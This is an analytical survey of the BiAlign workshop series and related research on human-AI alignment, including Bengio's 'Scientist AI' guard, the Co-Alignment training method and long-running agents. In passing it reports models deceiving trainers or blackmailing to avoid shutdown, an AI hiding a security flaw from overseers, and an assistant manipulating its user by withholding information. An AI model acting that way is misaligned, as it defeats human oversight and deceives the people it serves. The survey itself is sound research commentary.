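The workshop closest to BiAlign in subject was the Workshop on Human-AI Coevolution, which ICLR (2025) hosted in Singapore the day before. Its organisers also wanted to study how people and AI change each other, and one of their seven topics was "Bidirectional Learning Beyond Performance Metrics". They put more weight than BiAlign did on change over time and on institutions such as healthcare and criminal justice. Someone studying how judges' decisions shift after a year with a risk-scoring program would have fitted better there than someone designing a tool for correcting a chatbot, whose work was closer to BiAlign's. Many of the 15 organisers on ICLR's list work on robotics or automated decision-making. Diyi Yang helped organise both workshops, although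 ICLR's workshop chairs were trying to avoid having the same people appear in many workshops.

The Representational Alignment workshop, also at ICLR (2025), brought together researchers from machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science. There, "alignment" means similarity between representations, such as those of people and models. If people find a dog more like a wolf than like a chair, researchers can check whether a model's internal activity for "dog" is also closer to its activity for "wolf" than to its activity for "chair". A model could pass this test and still act against its user's wishes, so the workshop's goal largely differs from BiAlign's, though both use the word "alignment".

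Training on human feedback relies on a formula for how people choose between answers, and the ICML workshops examined whether such formulas are realistic. ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*, held in July 2025, drew on machine learning, cognitive science, behavioural psychology and economics. Its six organisers included Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, who had worked together on reward functions that change. In a workshop paper, Liu, Zhang and Choi found that indirect feedback in conversations with chatbots helps researchers understand users but is a noisy signal for training. This may help to explain why, as the 2024 review noted, few studies used such feedback.

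### Was HCI absent from alignment workshops?

The BiAlign organisers justified their series partly by pointing to a lack of HCI involvement. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* cites the 2024 workshops on pluralism, human feedback and representation as examples of growing interest within AI research, but describes the voice of HCI as "notably absent".

The 2025 ICML workshop gives this some support, because its description lists four fields and leaves out HCI. But HCI researchers would recognise at least two of its talks as close to their own work. Matthew Luebbers gave the first invited talk, on explaining decisions in teams of people and robots, and another talk presented Copilot Arena, which evaluates coding models in everyday use.

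The Coevolution workshop fits the claim less well. It opened for submissions in December 2024, four months before BiAlign first met, and one of its organisers, Hariharan Subramonyam, is an HCI researcher. Research on pluralistic alignment also had links to HCI. Mitchell Gordon's paper on jury learning won a best paper award at CHI in 2022, and he later co-wrote *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*.

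These lists don't establish who took part in the three 2024 workshops, but they suggest that HCI researchers were a minority in alignment research by 2025 and that "absent" overstates the gap. BiAlign made them more prominent at ICLR, with several among the organisers and Myers among the speakers. Meeting at CHI as well probably helped more, since many HCI researchers never attend a machine learning conference.

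### Public opinion and extreme risks at NeurIPS

The last of the 2025 events was a two-and-a-half-hour tutorial on human-AI alignment, held on 2 December at NeurIPS in San Diego. Shen taught it with Gordon, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. The outline ran from "Preferences, Values, and Morals" to "AI Safety & Extreme Risks".

Gordon spoke about how a model can respond to moral questions on which people disagree. It can set out the range of reasonable answers, or answer from a viewpoint the user selects. He warned that broad categories of viewpoint could lead to stereotyping, as seen in Kim and colleagues' results. He also described an attempt to collect public views on the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The team looked for the largest gaps between participants' views and the document, and drafted changes in two ways.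 In one, a reasoning model proposed edits and kept those that agreed better with participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the edits, and a model checked whether participants' stated reasons supported them. Gordon listed the sample size and the legitimacy of the process among the project's limitations.

Kalai dealt with how language models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, and developers who choose the top scorer end up with a model that makes things up. He proposed giving partial credit for admitting ignorance and telling the model in the question how much credit it would get. With credit of 0.25, guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance only if the model is more than 25% sure.

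Such tests cannot catch some failures. Kalai pointed to theoretical work showing that an AI system could hide a security flaw in a program so well that even a superintelligent overseer could not find it. This limits how much BiAlign can achieve by teaching people to check AI output.

Bengio started from reports of models that deceived their trainers or resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He argued that an AI system needs both the ability and the intention to do deliberate harm, and that since future systems will certainly have the ability, researchers should remove the intention. His proposed "Scientist AI" would only estimate how likely statements are to be true, with no preference about what happens next. Its training data would distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that it could learn from human claims without treating them as facts. It could then act as a guard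 for other systems. If the limit were a 1% chance of serious harm and the Scientist AI estimated a 3% chance for a proposed action, it would block the action.

Bengio argued that such a predictor would not develop goals by accident, and he estimated how unlikely it is to pursue a goal by chance. If a task needs $N$ coordinated moves and a random move is right with probability $q$, the chance of success is $q^N$. For the board game Go he took $N = 100$ and $q = 0.01$, which gives $10^{-200}$. But he accepted that training is a directed search, which can find what chance would not. His argument therefore also requires that training only fits past data and never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions. Even then, his guarantee of honesty assumes enough data and computing power, and he gave no figure for how much is enough.

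Gordon wanted AI to reflect what a divided public thinks, while Bengio wanted to stop AI from acting on aims of its own. For Bengio's guard to work, someone has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. People disagree about both, and methods like Gordon's could help set the limit.

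## The 2026 meetings and the series' influence on research

The series returned to CHI in April 2026 with a full workshop in Barcelona. CHI 2026 (2025) accepted 69 workshops and scheduled this one for the afternoon of Wednesday 15 April, in two 90-minute sessions. Shen, Knearem and Mitra organised it with eight others, and four of the eleven worked at Google or OpenAI.

### Group work in Barcelona

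In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, their proposal, the organisers planned for 30 to 50 people, less than half the crowd at the 2025 session, so that everyone could join in. They chose four themes:

- **Values.** Which values should guide people and AI as they adapt to each other, and how can HCI help turn them into technical requirements?
- **Interfaces.** What designs let people steer and criticise AI?
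- **Evaluation.** How should researchers measure bidirectional alignment, both technically and socially?
- **Co-evolution.** How do the goals of alignment change as people and AI adapt?

The evaluation question shows that the organisers were still asking how to measure bidirectional alignment almost two years after they had defined it. Under the values theme, they cite Friedman's 1996 article on value-sensitive design, which the 2024 review had left out.

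Group work took up 65 of the 180 minutes. Participants would spend 35 minutes mapping problems and possible solutions, then 30 minutes writing an outline or short position piece together. Half an hour is enough for little more than an outline, so groups would have to keep working afterwards to produce a paper. The organisers promised a summary report, published proceedings and recordings. No account of the afternoon seems to have appeared, so it is unclear how many people came or whether any group finished a paper.

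*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026), which carries the workshop's name, is an example of the kind of work the workshop attracted. Shi argues that the interface raters use affects the quality of their feedback, although machine learning researchers usually treat it as a detail. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked raters to rank between four and nine answers at once. Ranking $K$ answers produces $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so ranking four answers produces 6 comparisons and ranking nine produces 36.

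Shi divides the process into stages. The system selects some of the AI's outputs, turns them into a form that people can take in and displays them. The rater explores the display and then gives a judgement, which developers convert into training data. Two interfaces that Shi helped to build change different stages:

- **Interactive groupwise comparison** is for training simulated robots and similar agents. It sorts many recorded behaviours into clusters, and the rater compares two groups instead of two single clips. If each group holds five clips, one judgement covers 25 possible pairs. The cost is some noise, since the best clip in the losing group may be better than the worst clip in the winning one.
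- **DxHF** is for language models. A second model breaks two competing answers into separate factual claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between claims on the same point. The rater can then see where the answers differ without rereading both.

Shi leaves the retraining to AI researchers. This division of labour is sensible and helps close the gap the 2024 review found between HCI's knowledge and model training. But it belongs to the older half of the framework, in which people shape AI.

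By then, the organisers' vocabulary had spread elsewhere at CHI. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a full conference paper on explanations that both a person and an AI system can edit, has "Toward Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment" in its subtitle. A workshop on user interfaces for AI agents also listed bidirectional alignment among its topics, though its organisers included Knearem and Jeffrey Bigham, both co-authors of the 2024 review. Researchers interested in people's understanding and control of AI could also attend the sixth workshop on human-centred explainable AI or the second on human oversight of AI systems that week (CHI 2026).

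### From "bidirectional" to "dynamic" at NeurIPS

The Barcelona proposal promised a companion workshop for machine learning researchers. This is probably the *NeurIPS 2026 Workshop on Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems* (Shen, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), scheduled for Friday 11 December in Sydney. Shen and Divy Thakkar also organised the Barcelona workshop, Dawn Song helped organise the 2025 ICLR workshop, and Yoshua Bengio taught in the NeurIPS tutorial. However, the organisers do not call it a BiAlign event on its NeurIPS page, and they have dropped "bidirectional" from the title.

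"Coupled" keeps part of the idea of bidirectional alignment. Engineers call two systems coupled when each affects the other, as when two pendulums hang from the same beam. The term is more neutral than "bidirectional alignment" because it doesn't suggest that the influence is good. It also leaves out the 2024 framework's most distinctive aim, helping people to understand and criticise AI, since coupled systems need not understand anything.

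Organisers co-wrote only four of the 38 papers on the programme (Shen three and Nick Haber one), so most of the contributors come from outside the organising team. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a machine learning researcher who had already studied two-way adaptation, co-wrote one paper. The 2024 review did not cite his cooperative game between person and robot. Eric Gilbert, a critic from HCI who had equated sensible alignment with human-centred computing, co-wrote two papers, one of them with Shen.

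### Who cites the framework

Researchers sometimes cite work that they have heard of but not used. Shi's paper, written for the series' own workshop, cites the 2024 review once, as a source for the general problem of making AI follow human values. The paper takes its structure from research on data visualisation and its idea of evaluation alignment from Terry and colleagues.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) is closer to the framework. It cites the NeurIPS version of the review, and its title uses the framework's name but challenges one of its assumptions, since the Barcelona organisers had listed trust among the wider effects that researchers should evaluate. The 2025 paper on education likewise applied the idea of bidirectional alignment to schools. *DuoSketch* (2026), on pairs of people who develop designs with AI, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical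 Priorities* (2026) also cite the NeurIPS version. These two papers' subjects have little in common, which suggests that the review is becoming a standard reference for the broad sense of "alignment".

Other researchers reached similar ideas by drawing on different work. In September 2025, Yubo Li and Weiyi Song published *Co-Alignment*, whose subtitle describes alignment as "Bidirectional Human-AI Cognitive Adaptation". None of its 79 references is to Shen and colleagues. *Co-Alignment* cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as early work on two-way adaptation, along with research on teams of AI agents and on how people coordinate. Counting every paper with "bidirectional" in its title as a product of the workshop series would therefore overstate the series' influence.

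### Co-Alignment and its simulated partner

Li and Song turned mutual adaptation into a training method and tested it on a navigation game. An AI agent has to cross an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles on 20 to 30% of its squares. It sees only the 3-by-3 area around it, while its partner sees the whole map. They exchange short messages such as "N" or "3". The team gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 0.05 for each unit of message.

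The partner is also a program. It misreports a message 5% of the time, and after hearing from the agent it has a 10% chance of revising its table of what to say in which situation. Each round of training has six steps:

1. The agent and the simulated person play a batch of games.
2. The method updates the simulated person's behaviour to earn more points.
3. It updates the agent's behaviour in the same way.
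4. It adjusts the agent's messages, together with a component that translates the simulated person's internal representation of the game into the agent's.
5. It updates an "instructor", a further program that gives the simulated person hints and pays a penalty for each one.
6. It checks how far both partners have moved from their starting behaviour and changes the penalty for moving too far.

The limit in step 6 is the most interesting part. For each partner the method adds a penalty of

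$$\lambda \cdot \max(0,\ D - \tau), \qquad D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the original probability of each action, $p_i$ is the new one, $\tau$ is the permitted drift and $\lambda$ sets the price of exceeding it. Suppose the simulated person at first sends "N" and "E" equally often and the permitted drift is 0.1. A shift to 70% "N" gives $D = 0.08$ and costs nothing. A shift to 90% gives $D = 0.37$, which is 0.27 over the limit. The price $\lambda$ keeps rising while a partner is over the limit and falls, eventually to zero, once it is back within it.

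This limits how far a partner moves but not in which direction. A news app under such a limit could still nudge its user slightly towards outrage, and the limit would equally restrict a change she would welcome. The method would also be harder to apply to real users. It can hold back the simulated person because it is training that person's program. With a real user, developers could restrict only the AI, and they would have to estimate how far the user had moved and how much of the change the AI had caused.

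The trained pair reached the goal in 85.5% of games, compared with 70.3% for a version in which only the agent adapted, and took 53.8 steps on average instead of 59.7. The abstract reports a 46% improvement in "synergy", based on a score that rose from 56.3 to 82.2. That score combines synergy with a measure of how different the partners are, so it can rise without any improvement in their teamwork. Li and Song also report 23% better robustness in unfamiliar conditions, but no table gives the underlying scores.

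The comparison does not isolate mutual adaptation, because Li and Song's one-way version fixed the simulated person's behaviour and also removed the instructor, the message learning and the translator. Any of these changes could explain the gain. They also report that "mutual adaptation" rose from 27.2% to 89.6%, but a low score for the one-way version is to be expected, since one of its partners could not adapt.

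The tests of 15 variants of the full method raise a larger problem. The variants' success rates range from 3 to 16%, far below the main result of 85.5%, though Li and Song describe the test conditions as the same. All 15 rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that Li and Song ran 32 games per variant instead of the 500 they describe. Until someone explains the difference in success rates, the main result deserves little weight.

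Li and Song acknowledge that they tested no real people and that no game lasted more than 80 steps. Their evidence about people is weaker than that of Nikolaidis and colleagues, who in 2016 watched 69 people decide whether to follow a robot. *Co-Alignment* adds a precise way to write down a limit on mutual influence, which the 2024 review lacked.

### How rare is mutual adaptation?

Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, give a rough idea of how much research covers adaptation by both people and AI. They read 124 candidate studies, kept 44 and added 6 by following references. Of these 50 works, 7 involved mutual adaptation, 8 involved adaptation by the AI alone, and 12 involved adaptation by people alone. In the other 23, neither adapted because the study covered a single encounter. Only 11 works followed people beyond one episode.

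They chose works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, so 7 in 50 is not an estimate for the whole field. More works recorded people adapting to AI than AI adapting to people, which fits poorly with the BiAlign organisers' complaint that researchers neglect the human side. Little research follows both sides long enough to see each respond to the other. Such research might also find that adaptation does harm. Moghaddam and Alipour describe evidence that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the distinctive knowledge that made a person useful to the team.

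Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose treating that kind of change as the central problem. In their view, people partly construct their preferences while using technology, so alignment means controlling how preferences develop. Users' shifting standards in the 2025 paper on data-prompt co-evolution are a small example of such construction. *Constructive Alignment* cites both Carroll and colleagues and the 2025 Human-AI Coevolution workshop. The word "control" is uncomfortable here because someone must decide which preferences people should end up with.

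A whole conference, HCOMP, has moved in the same direction. It began as a meeting on human computation and crowdsourcing, the organised use of many people for tasks such as labelling data. According to ACM HCOMP's *1st CFP* (2026), its permanent core theme is now "human-AI complementarity and alignment". Complementarity means that a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. Crowdsourcing researchers had their own reasons to take up alignment, since they had long studied the paid raters on whom human feedback training depends. A permanent conference theme will probably give such work a more regular place to publish than an annual workshop does.

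### Should autonomous AI come first?

In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) take up the most direct challenge to this research programme, which is that it concentrates on the wrong systems. Tongshuang (Sherry) Wu, one of the paper's seven authors, had helped to organise BiAlign's 2025 meetings.

Their main example is a programmer with an AI coding assistant. She accepts its suggestions quickly at first, starts checking them after it makes mistakes, and relaxes again once it proves reliable. Standard training gives each answer its own score. Chen and colleagues would instead add up the rewards over the whole course of the work:

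$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^*(x_t, a^H_t, a^{AI}_t; \tau_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^{AI}_t$ are what the person and the AI do, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that happened before.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the programmer rates code presented confidently at 8 and code with a warning about a doubtful line at 6. Scoring each answer separately favors the confident code. But if she stops checking after four confident answers and misses a serious bug in the fifth, rated −10, the total is 22, while five answers with warnings would total 30.

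Chen and colleagues developed the argument from a two-day workshop in September 2025 with 70 participants from 43 institutions, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. They divided the participants into six groups with a similar mix of disciplines. The barrier participants named most often was a lack of theory about how people and AI interact. They also pointed out that companies hold most of the data on real use, and that the field has few long-term studies and no standard measures. These are the views of people who applied to attend a workshop on human-AI teams. However, the paper reports who took part and what they concluded, which no public account of the Barcelona workshop does.

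One of the three objections the paper answers is that good teamwork depends on how work is organised, which HCI researchers can handle without changing how developers train models. Chen and colleagues reply that training matters too, because a model's behaviour affects what people check and delegate. They also accept that human-AI teams often fail to beat the better partner working alone. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which teams on average failed to do so.

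Another objection is that a system rewarded for the long-term result might manipulate its user. An assistant could, for example, hide information to make the programmer more careful. Chen and colleagues answer that this risk strengthens the case for research. That is a good reason to study such training, but not a reason for companies to use it.

The remaining objection is that if AI systems will increasingly work alone or with other AI systems, researchers should perhaps align those first. Chen and colleagues reply that their approach complements work on autonomous systems and covers an "increasingly important class" of shared work. They justify both kinds of research but do not say which should come first when people and money are limited.

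Recent progress makes the question more pressing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. That length was about one hour in March 2025 and has grown rapidly since. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of skilled work and an agent reports back whenever it reaches its limit. A person would see its work 100 times if the limit were one hour, but only four times if it were 25 hours. The joint history that Chen and colleagues want to optimise would then contain very few human actions.

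METR's tasks are mostly in software, and many have answers a computer can check. People may still need to step in often where the goal is vague, as in planning a school curriculum. But the objection seems right about harm an agent might do on purpose. An agent with aims of its own could do a lot of damage between two of those four meetings, and better turn-taking would not stop it.

The remaining meetings would matter more, however. An agent working at its limit fails half of the time, so someone has to check which tasks failed. *SPEAR*, which cites the paper by Chen and colleagues, treats clarification, pausing, visibility and correction as ways to keep an agent aligned after its release. For long-running agents, the first parts of human-AI interaction to work on are agreeing on the task before the agent starts, being able to stop it, and checking a day or more of its work at once.
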